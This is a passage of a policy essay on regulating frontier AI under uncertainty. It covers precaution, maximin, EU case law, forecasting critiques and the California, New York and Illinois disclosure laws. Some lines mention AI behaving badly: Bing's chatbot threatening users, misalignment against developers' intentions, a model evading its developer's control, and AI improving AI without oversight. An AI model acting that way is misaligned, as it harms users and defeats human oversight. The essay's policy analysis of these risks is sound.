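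Druzin and colleagues also favour the strong version. They would put the burden of proof on developers, who have most of the relevant information, and keep AI products off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood". They acknowledge that this reading does not yet have enough international support. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty it was interpreting. The standard Druzin and colleagues propose would also be close to a ban on general-purpose models, since users keep finding new uses for them after release.

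Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is one of the best-known critics of the precautionary principle, but even he supports precaution against some catastrophic risks. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he calls the general principle incoherent because precautions create dangers of their own. He replaces it with a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for potentially catastrophic risks to which people cannot assign probabilities. Under this principle, regulators should build in a large margin of safety and choose the cheapest way to achieve it. This is a weaker economic test than cost-benefit analysis because regulators compare the costs of different ways to achieve the protection without judging whether its benefits justify those costs.

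Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, says that planning for the worst case makes most sense when:

- the worst outcome of one option is much worse than the worst outcome of the other;
- the two options do not differ hugely in what they could gain;
- choosing the safer option does not cause extremely large losses.

He adds that strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He thinks AI may be such a case, but says that eliminating its worst-case scenarios would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. His principle therefore supports a moderately costly safety test much better than it supports a ban.

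### Maximin with two possible outcomes

Maximin is the decision rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a regulator must decide whether to require the cyberattack test. The numbers below stand for the overall effect on society.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Rule | 90 | −50 | −50 |

Under maximin, the regulator chooses the rule because the worst outcome is −50 with it and −1,000 without it. The regulator doesn't need a probability, and the payoffs for a safe model don't affect the choice. The regulator would still choose the rule if a safe model were worth 10,000 without it, which is why Sunstein's conditions on gains and losses matter. The table meets those conditions because the rule lowers the payoff by only 10 if the model is safe and raises it by 950 if the model is dangerous.

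To maximize expected payoff, a regulator needs p, the probability that the model is dangerous. The rule does better if 950p is greater than 10(1 − p), that is, if p is above about 1%. If experts agree only that p is between 2% and 30%, the rule is better throughout that range and the regulator does not need maximin. If the range is 0.1% to 8%, as in the multiplication above, comparing expected payoffs does not settle the choice, and the regulator may turn to maximin.

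Economists have objected that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow maximin, because it gives up any gain, however likely, to avoid a slightly worse disaster, however unlikely. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes the probabilities are known, and when they are unknown, the regulator cannot say that the disaster is unlikely. But he accepts that complete ignorance is rare and that officials can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

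### A disaster caused by the rule

If the test might delay a model that people urgently need, for example to defend hospitals during a cyberattack or find a cure in a pandemic, that possibility adds a column to the table.

| | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Model is safe and urgently needed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | −1,000 | 100 | −1,000 |
| Rule | 90 | −50 | −1,100 | −1,100 |

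A regulator using maximin would now reject the rule, however unlikely the new scenario is, even when the rule has the higher expected payoff. For example, if the model has a 5% chance of being dangerous and a 0.1% chance of being urgently needed during the delay, the expected payoff is about 82 with the rule and 45 without it. At a 5% chance of danger, the rule has the lower expected payoff only if the new scenario's probability exceeds about 3.2%.

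Treating every column as equally likely does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how many scenarios someone has written down. With the rule, the average outcome is better in the first table (20, against −450 without it) but worse in the second (about −353, against −267).

The second table also supports part of an objection in Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002). He argued that risks lie on all sides, so taking precautions against all of them would forbid every step, "including no step at all". If precaution means avoiding any option that might end in disaster, the regulator may neither adopt the rule nor go without it. Maximin avoids this paralysis by choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, though options can tie. But supporters of the rule could add a scenario worth −1,200 if it is not adopted, and opponents could answer with one worth −1,300 if it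 is. The choice would then depend on who could imagine the worse disaster. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls this decision rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it is likely to reduce well-being.

Defenders of precaution have three main replies.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would count only scenarios that meet a minimum standard of plausibility. An opponent would have to explain how a three-week delay could cause a catastrophe, for instance by identifying an attack that the new model could stop and the previous one could not. Supporters would have to explain how the model could help an attacker. The test excludes baseless scenarios on both sides, but as Sunstein points out, anyone who dismisses a scenario as unrealistic has already made some judgement about its probability. Someone also has to decide how plausible a scenario must be, which would be hard without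 considering how bad the harm would be.

A second reply gives extra weight to irreversible harm. A government can repeal a testing rule, but developers cannot recall a model once copies have spread. This is a good reason to prefer an early, temporary delay to an early, unrestricted release. It does not fully resolve the problem in the second table, because deaths among people waiting for a cure are also irreversible. A better reply is to change the rule so that the regulator can waive the test in an emergency. If that limited the worst outcome to −200, the rule would again be the maximin choice.

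The remaining reply is to limit how much a precaution may cost. Suppose the rule cut the value of a safe model from 100 to 10, rather than to 90. Maximin would still choose the rule in the first table, but a regulator who went by expected payoffs would choose it only if the chance of danger exceeded about 9%. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious hazards that are up to 90% likely. If it spent whatever maximin required on the first catastrophe, it might have nothing left for the hazards it could be fairly sure of. A limit on cost prevents this, but setting the limit requires part of the comparison that maximin was supposed to avoid.

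Together these replies leave a modest form of precaution, in which a regulator may guard against a plausible catastrophe if the burden of doing so is tolerable. This form is less distinctive than the strong version or pure maximin, but much easier to defend.

### Precaution in European law

The EU has used the precautionary principle for decades, and its institutions mostly hold the weak version. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows its use only when someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation has failed to determine the risk with enough certainty. Under the Communication, officials should consider a minority scientific opinion if its holders are credible. They may also decide to do nothing, fund research or warn the public.

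The Commission allows the strong version in some cases. Medicines, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, so their makers must supply evidence of safety. For other products, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the EU's official summary, says authorities may require a producer to prove the absence of danger in individual cases, but not as a general rule.

The courts defined the limits of the precautionary principle more precisely in 2002. The EU had banned an antibiotic that farmers used to make animals grow faster, because resistant bacteria might pass from animals to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the EU had misjudged the risk and misapplied the principle. According to UNEP, the UN's environment agency, the Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims, even though the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that there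 was no immediate risk.

The case note *Precautionary Principle* quotes *Pfizer*, which held that the institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real, but had to assess it scientifically first and could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk". Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) shows that courts still apply this test. They also refuse to make a protective measure depend on proof that no risk exists, because such proof is practically impossible.

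The cyberattack test would probably meet the standard in *Pfizer*. Laboratories can measure whether a model finds and exploits weaknesses in software, so the hazard is more than conjecture even if nobody knows how many attackers will use the model. A rule justified only by the danger of extinction would be harder to defend because it would depend mainly on expert opinion and partial precedents like Tokson's, which a court might not accept as a scientific assessment.

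In *Artegodan*, also from 2002, drug companies challenged a Commission order to withdraw several slimming drugs. Druzin and colleagues report that the court held that precaution applies to health, consumer safety and the environment in all EU activities, and that authorities must put these interests ahead of economic ones. The companies still won, because the court found that the Commission lacked the power to make the order and had no new scientific evidence to justify it.

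*Artegodan* would help a regulator answer a developer that complained only of lost sales. It would help much less in the second table, where the rule delays a cure or a defence for hospitals, because health interests then count both for and against the rule.

### How precaution and proportionality fit together

The European Commission assigns precaution and proportionality to different stages. Precaution allows officials to act when science cannot settle how large a risk is, and whether they do so is an "eminently political decision" that depends on how much risk society will accept. Proportionality then limits the measure they choose. Officials must look for a less restrictive alternative, as usual, but they also must not aim for zero risk. They must compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, including non-economic ones, and review the measure as the science develops.

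The regulator could require the cyberattack test if it had evidence that a model can exploit software, even without knowing how likely an attack is. Under the principle of proportionality, it would then have to consider a shorter test or an emergency waiver, and drop the test if research showed that the results weren't useful.

This arrangement is sensible, but it constrains regulators less than it seems to. The Commission asks for measures proportional to the *chosen* level of protection. If politicians choose a very high level, a strict measure may be the only one that achieves it, and an incomplete risk assessment can narrow the options further. The Commission accepts that a total ban may sometimes be the only possible response. The balancing step of the three-step test is then the main safeguard against an extreme choice, but it is fairly weak.

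Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, finds both precaution and proportionality in the Act's four risk categories, treating the bans on practices such as social scoring as precaution and the lighter duties for less risky systems as proportionality. The bans are a rather weak example of precaution, since a legislator could be certain about the effects of social scoring and still oppose it as a violation of rights. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that risk frameworks derived from precaution do not suit generative models, and recommends rules for specific applications instead.

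Precaution is probably less useful to people who think a rule is too lax. *Judicial review of compliance with the precautionary principle from Paraquat to Blaise* argues that the EU's Court has applied a quantitative threshold when people challenge regulatory acts on that ground. The article accepts this as legally tenable but says it does not do justice to the principle. The problem would be acute for frontier AI, because challengers would need numbers, and precaution is usually invoked because those numbers are missing.

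For frontier models, the AI Act falls between the weak and strong versions. Article 55 makes providers produce much of the evidence about their models' dangers, which is part of what Druzin and his co-authors want. But it does not require them to get the Commission's approval before release.

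## The case for waiting until the evidence is stronger

Supporters of waiting argue that if nobody can estimate a danger well, a government has no good basis for restricting people's freedom to avoid it. Supporters of precaution draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for waiting in detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

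### Three ways to support a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction from past events, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's personal judgement. They argue that all three methods fail for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

Insurers use induction to estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form a "reference class". Their estimate might vary by 20% depending on the class they choose. For extinction by AI, forecasters have proposed classes such as extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. None of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which are the main points in doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they think extinction by AI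 is too unlike anything on record for induction to work.

Astronomers estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike partly by deduction. They can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed, and they can use physics to calculate roughly how large an impact would have to be to ruin global agriculture. No comparable theory links AI research to extinction. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but that comparison is much shakier, and it has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the AI.

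The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement, and judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among specialist forecasters, even though the participants had spent months trying to persuade each other. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions is very weak evidence of skill at forecasting rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the correct probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. To be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, an observer would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

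Those numbers overstate the difficulty because they are based on two forecasters answering different questions. If both answer the same questions, much of the luck in their scores cancels out, and by a rough calculation about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. But nobody has 1,000 settled questions about events that resemble extinction, so the criticism still holds for forecasts of extinction.

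Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. In addition, one of the scoring rules imposes an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high.

Narayanan and Kapoor finally appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a company may act on a guess, but a state that imposes burdens on people owes them reasons they can examine. If a government banned models that anyone can download, for example, a small business that relied on one could fairly ask why. An official who answered that experts put the risk at 3% would not be giving the business a reason it could check.

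Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development, but they support policies that would help across a range of risk estimates, even if the true risk were negligible. They also accept forecasts of milestones, such as a model's performance on a useful task, because forecasters can build a track record on them.

### Later versions of the argument

Narayanan and Kapoor still list the 2024 essay as foundational in *At a glance*, their guide to their own essays. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they add that nobody can reliably estimate the effects of policies either. Restricting powerful models might reduce the danger, or it might concentrate AI in a few companies, where a single leak or flaw would do more damage. They therefore prefer resilience, preparing society to withstand harm and recover from it.

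Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true level may be zero and research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled whether it would. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on how events unfold and observation is unlikely to settle it. They consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against its users' or developers' intentions, by far the most speculative AI risk they discuss.

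In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes that policymakers can set such risks aside. The asteroid example gives this objection some support. Astronomers did not know whether the true risk was zero, but an estimate of 2% was enough to justify more measurement. It would not have justified evacuating a continent, so the example also supports matching the response to the evidence.

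In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and his co-authors (2025) find that the two camps substantially agree on near-term policy. Commenting on figures that Anthropic published in September 2026, Narayanan wrote that a closed loop, in which AI improves AI without enough human oversight, is arguably a more important and more tractable target for regulation than thresholds for computing power or harm.

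### From extinction to misuse

The 2024 argument is much weaker against forecasts of misuse. Hackers have shut down hospital networks before, so officials have at least a rough reference class. Evaluations such as CyberGym already test some steps of an attack. Forecasters can also build a track record on questions that resolve within a year or two.

Suppose six attacks have shut down hospital networks in a country over the past ten years, and experts think a new model could raise the rate by 10% to 100%. The forecast is then 0.06 to 0.6 extra attacks a year. The range is wide, but an official could compare it with the cost of a test and explain to a developer where both ends came from. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, a high estimate from the AI experts and a low one from the specialist forecasters differed by a factor of at least 100, and neither group had a quantitative model to explain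 the gap.

The evidence is still weakest on behaviour, and Narayanan and Kapoor note a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use AI. Databases of AI incidents rely on news reports, which cover only the cases that journalists hear about and choose to publish.

Their case against restricting models to prevent misuse therefore depends less on probability than on whether restrictions work. A persuasive email can advertise a product or steal a password, and the model writing it has no information about which the user intends, so they would put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) adds that freely downloadable models are only months behind the most capable ones, so withholding a dangerous model gains little time. They would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies find and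 fix weaknesses.

Narayanan and Kapoor say a restriction needs a stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm, if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, or if it bypasses normal lawmaking. The cyberattack test would meet the first two conditions, since it anticipates attacks and burdens the developer rather than the attacker. A legislature could avoid the third by enacting the test as an ordinary statute. Narayanan and Kapoor have little objection to voluntary evaluations before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They would probably object much more to the power to withhold a model that failed.

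Resilience costs money too, and hospitals and taxpayers have to pay for the repairs instead of AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that governments have so far done too little and that the United States is not good at policies that need many agencies to cooperate. If hospitals will take three years to secure their systems, even a delay of a few months might prevent some attacks, and a regulator could reasonably want both the delay and the security work.

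### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the risk an AI model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as part of a varied group that wants strong evidence before governments commit themselves.

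Comparing the risk with and without a new AI model is sensible, because a rule cannot prevent harm that would happen just as easily without the model. But the result depends on the baseline. Suppose that 5% of attempted attacks succeed when attackers have only the internet and ordinary software, 20% succeed with AI models that are already available, and 22% would succeed with the new model. The new model adds 17 successful attacks per 100 attempts compared with the internet and ordinary software alone, but only 2 compared with the models already available.

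A developer will prefer the second comparison, and it is usually the right one for a decision about a single model. If a regulator withheld the new model, attackers would use an old one, and the success rate would fall only from 22% to 20%. But if the regulator approves every model that adds no more than 3 percentage points to what is already available, six models in a row could each add 3 points and together raise the success rate by 18 points. When setting rules for the whole industry, the regulator should compare a world with those rules to a world without them, including all the later models the rules would affect.

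Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies. They say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about biological weapons is already widely available online. They also point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws faster than people can, and that defenders learned to use them. These comparisons show that a new capability does not automatically create a new danger, but not that any added danger is small. A model might help someone apply information that they could already find but could not use. Researchers would have to measure that effect directly.

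The baseline should also include defence. If hospitals use the new model to repair flaws, the share of attacks that succeed might fall below 20% even though each attacker has a better tool. Other developers may also release something similar soon, so the benefit of withholding a model may last only a few months. A regulator therefore has to consider what will be available next spring as well as what is available today. That requires a forecast, although the test was supposed to replace forecasts with evidence.

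### Howell on harms that nobody can foresee

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, Bronwyn Howell objects to risk management itself because it requires a regulator or company to identify what could go wrong before deciding how to prevent it. This approach may suit older AI programs built on precise rules, but generative models adapt constantly and people use them in complicated social settings. Howell argues that risk management rules cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

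She recommends rules for particular uses of AI, as does the institute's paper on precaution, and adds arrangements for repairing harm after it occurs. Insurance could spread the losses without discouraging companies from developing new products. For instance, a hospital that used AI to schedule operations might follow medical rules and carry insurance against the system's mistakes.

Howell is right that no test can look for a danger nobody has thought of, but a regulator can order tests for known dangers, such as help with hacking, without claiming to foresee the rest. Insurance works best for losses that are frequent enough to price and small enough to pay. If a company with $10 billion in assets and insurance caused a $1 trillion loss, its victims could recover at most 1% of it. Compensation is even harder to get when the attacker is anonymous and nobody can show which model he used.

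### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the demand for proof

Casper and colleagues argue that calls for more evidence have a bad history. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should not act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science "too uncertain to justify drastic action". Tobacco and fossil fuel companies encouraged such doubts, and governments acted years later than they should have. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped delay action, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

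Casper and colleagues also think the evidence about AI is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. Some social effects are hard to measure in a laboratory. A lack of past accidents can also mislead people about risk, as when the space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

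The tobacco comparison is weaker than it looks, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already reported that smoking causes lung cancer. The industry was disputing strong evidence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are pointing out that evidence about extinction is missing. The history shows that people can misuse a demand for proof, but not that everyone who demands it does, and Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating those people as a uniform group. Some precedents also support waiting. The US government once restricted encryption software because it might help criminals, then largely gave up, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

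Casper and colleagues' proposal is stronger than their analogy. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that a lack of evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

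They list 15 goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI, and developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, hire outside assessors, monitor models after release and report serious incidents. Developers would also document their security, computing power and shutdown procedures, with redacted versions for the public. Other goals include protecting whistleblowers and letting courts compare a developer's practices with those of its competitors. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine goals and partly met five, while Britain met one.

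Documentation matters so much because companies may have a reason to avoid it. Lawyers commonly warn them that a written record of a danger can help an opponent in court. If a statute requires that record, a company can no longer protect itself by not writing the danger down.

A developer might object that the paperwork is expensive, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that large developers have already promised to take many of these steps, and that if the information persuades legislators to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work. I find the second reply convincing but the first less so, because a promise made by three large companies is a poor guide to the burden on a smaller one.

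Narayanan and Kapoor support several of the same measures as Casper and colleagues, including transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The two groups therefore disagree much less about a rule that only requires a developer to run the cyberattack test and report the result than about one that lets the regulator keep the model off the market.

### Uncertainty in both directions

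Defenders of forecasting say that people make forecasts about unique events even when they don't use numbers. A minister who calls a risk "negligible" is making one, and listeners may take the word to mean anything from 1 in 50 to 1 in a million. A number is easier to challenge. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the power grid within two years at 1%, and another puts it at 80%. The evidence would favour the second adviser by 80 to 1 if the attack happened, and the first by about 5 to 1 if it did not.

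Forecasts of unique events can also be useful in practice. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined estimate that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they would say that wars have a much better reference class than extinction by AI does. Misuse of AI is probably closer to war in this respect.

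A reader of the 2024 essay raised a more difficult objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to *increase* existential risk, which is itself a forecast of an unprecedented event. They answer that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That may justify leaving developers free when the evidence is poor, but it does not support the further claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk.

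### The evidence dilemma

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities change quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Governments risk adopting useless or unnecessary rules if they act early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

The cost of each mistake depends partly on how easily the government can reverse it. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if a danger is real. Suppose also that the danger has a 10% chance of being real, and that everyone will know after one year whether it is. The table shows the expected cost over ten years, without discounting.

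| Choice | Harm in the first year | Cost of the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year, then adopt the rule if the danger is real | $100 million | $45 million | $145 million |
| Adopt the rule now and repeal it if the danger is not real | $0 | $95 million | $95 million |
| Adopt the rule now with no chance of repeal | $0 | $500 million | $500 million |

Under the same forecast, acting early is the best choice if the government can repeal the rule and the worst if it cannot. Supporters of waiting often doubt that repeal will be easy. In Schlott's *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the AI entrepreneur Oren Etzioni supports regulation but says he is "terrified" of what happens when frightened politicians regulate something they don't understand.

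The example also assumes that the evidence will arrive whether or not the government acts. If it arrives only when the government acts, a year of waiting costs $100 million in expected harm and leaves the government no better informed. The argument for process rules is strongest in this case. A government that wants to wait should be able to say what evidence it is waiting for and who will collect it.

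### Who should bear the burden of proof

Whoever bears the burden of proof loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Narayanan and Kapoor place that burden on the state, while Druzin and his co-authors place it on developers.

The case for placing the burden of proof on the state is strongest when a rule takes away something valuable. Placing the full burden on developers would come close to a ban, as would the strong version of the precautionary principle. The state can also coerce people in ways a company cannot, and people can fairly expect reasons before it does so.

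Developers should arguably bear the burden of proof because they create the risk, profit from it and hold most of the information. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle that the state should not restrict people based on controversial beliefs can also support those exposed to the risk. A hospital patient, for example, could reasonably reject the belief that a model is safe enough to release, and nobody asked her to accept the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the state restricts the developer by banning the model but does not restrict the patient by allowing it. That difference is real, but people disagree about how much it matters when the state knows that a danger is plausible.

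Evidence cannot settle this disagreement, because the burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive. Better evidence would leave fewer doubtful cases, but regulators would still need a way to decide the rest. A regulator could study which burden has worked better in the past, but it would have to decide how convincing the study must be to change the rule, and which side should win if the results were unclear. Both decisions depend partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

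A regulator could set a higher standard of evidence for more restrictive rules. To require a test, it might only need to show a plausible way the model could help an attacker. Withholding the model might require good evidence that it adds substantially to what attackers can already do. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, as could Casper and colleagues, since both groups want stronger evidence for stronger restrictions.

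Narayanan and Kapoor would still disagree with Druzin and his co-authors about how to respond to some results. Suppose the test shows that a model finds more software flaws than its predecessor, but nobody can tell whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. Even if they all agreed on every figure in the test report, Narayanan and Kapoor would let the developer release the model, and Druzin and his co-authors would not.

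## Rules designed to gather evidence and tighten later

When forecasts conflict, supporters of evidence-gathering rules want legislatures to adopt cheap rules that produce information and to decide in advance which findings will trigger stricter ones. Fiscal and disaster policy already include such if-then arrangements. People who disagree about the danger can accept the same arrangement, because those who think the danger is imaginary expect that the stricter rules will never apply.

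### What information is worth to people who disagree

Consider again a strict rule that costs $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of harm a year if a danger is real. A government that bases its decision on expected costs should adopt the rule if the danger has more than a 5% chance of being real. Suppose a cheaper reporting rule would reveal whether the danger is real. The table shows the maximum value of this knowledge.

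| Chance that the danger is real | Best choice without the knowledge | Yearly value of the knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No strict rule | $0.95 million |
| 1% | No strict rule | $9.5 million |
| 5% | Either | $47.5 million |
| 20% | Strict rule | $40 million |
| 90% | Strict rule | $5 million |

If the government forecasts a 1% chance of danger, it would not adopt the strict rule based on that forecast alone. If it knew whether the danger was real, it would adopt the rule in the 1 case in 100 where it is and gain $950 million, which averages $9.5 million across all cases. At 20%, it would adopt the rule anyway, and knowing whether the danger was real would save it $50 million in the 80% of cases where the rule is useless.

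Everyone whose forecast lies between 1% and 90% should therefore accept a reporting rule that costs $4 million a year, even though they disagree about the strict rule. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should refuse even the reporting rule. The figures are upper limits because real reports give only partial information. The reports have no value if the government would do the same thing whatever they contained.

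### "Trust but verify"

California adopted a version of this approach from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues argue that because developers know most about their own models, a state should let them use that expertise to manage risks, but make them publish what they do and give outsiders the means to check it.

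The report found that developers still had much to disclose. In a 2024 index, 14 major developers averaged 31% for transparency about how they reduced risks and 15% for transparency about what their models did once people were using them. Some companies' terms of service also restrict outside safety testing, so researchers who look for flaws risk losing their accounts or being sued. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for legal protection for such work, which the report supports.

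Bommasani and colleagues propose starting incident reporting with a narrow list of serious harms and widening it as officials learn, because a broad list could make the important reports hard to find. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The researchers admit that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with reactions to vaccines.

The argument for acting early comes partly from the history of the internet. In 1988 a student's self-copying program got into 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Researchers had warned about the network's weaknesses years before, but by then the design was hard to change. The example supports early rules, but it also suggests that tightening them later may be difficult, since legal designs can become fixed too. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's law,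 Ziosi (2026) expects the state's first choices to shape how it manages risks for years.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and to be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

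Newsom vetoed the bill the next month. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology trade association CCIA, attributes the veto to the bill's breadth and its failure to match duties to risks. In his veto message, Newsom warned that covering only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also rejected waiting for a catastrophe, and asked for rules informed by empirical study of what AI systems can do.

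SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, dropped SB 1047's duty of reasonable care but kept disclosure requirements. In its findings, the Legislature said that prompt incident reports would help the state respond if dangerous capabilities emerged. Brookings notes that much of the law codifies what major companies already claim to do, which helps explain why it met less resistance.

The new law uses the same computing-power threshold as SB 1047, so it does not address Newsom's objection about small models. This matters less in a disclosure law, because a misplaced threshold means the state misses some information. Under SB 1047, the same mistake would have imposed heavy duties on the wrong companies.

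New York also moved from prohibition towards disclosure. The RAISE Act as first passed would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). New York removed this ban when it amended the act to follow California's template.

### Three state laws compared

The three laws now share most of their definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the Illinois law closely follows the thresholds and structure of the other two. According to KPMG (2026), all three impose the same core duties, which are to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state.

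| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage | Essentially the same | Essentially the same |
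| Disclosure | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | Same template | Same template |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audits | Not required | Not required | Yearly from 2028 |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with many duties from 2028 |

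California's law also limits its definition of catastrophe to harms that come about in certain ways, such as a model helping with weapons of mass destruction or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" (quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*). A model that led 60 people to take the wrong medicine might therefore fall outside the definition.

The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated on purpose. California supplied the disclosure rules, New York added an oversight office, and Illinois added audits that no other American jurisdiction requires. If they did coordinate, the three laws look like a single scheme that tightened in steps, though legislators chose each step separately and no finding about AI triggered any of them.

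Some people who usually prefer light regulation support this approach. In 2024 the American Enterprise Institute published Howell's case against risk management rules. It also published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The reports have different authors, so they don't show that anyone changed their mind, but they suggest that disclosure is acceptable to a wider group than testing requirements are.

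### Computing power and revenue as stand-ins for risk

A legislature that wants evidence about dangerous models has to choose which models to ask about before it has that evidence. Most laws choose by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The American state laws set the threshold ten times higher.

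A common way to estimate the number of operations used in training is to multiply the model's number of parameters (the values adjusted in training) by the number of tokens (pieces of text) it trains on, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Training compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a regulator can check it, but it is only loosely related to danger. The California report points out that developers now need less training compute to reach a given level of performance, and that models now also improve by using more compute while they answer. Some dangerous models may therefore fall below a fixed compute threshold.

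A fixed threshold also covers more models as training runs grow. The report estimates that training runs for the most advanced models grow about fourfold a year. At that rate, developers go from the European threshold to the American one in about 20 months. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a threshold set too broadly subjects fairly benign models to unnecessary regulation.

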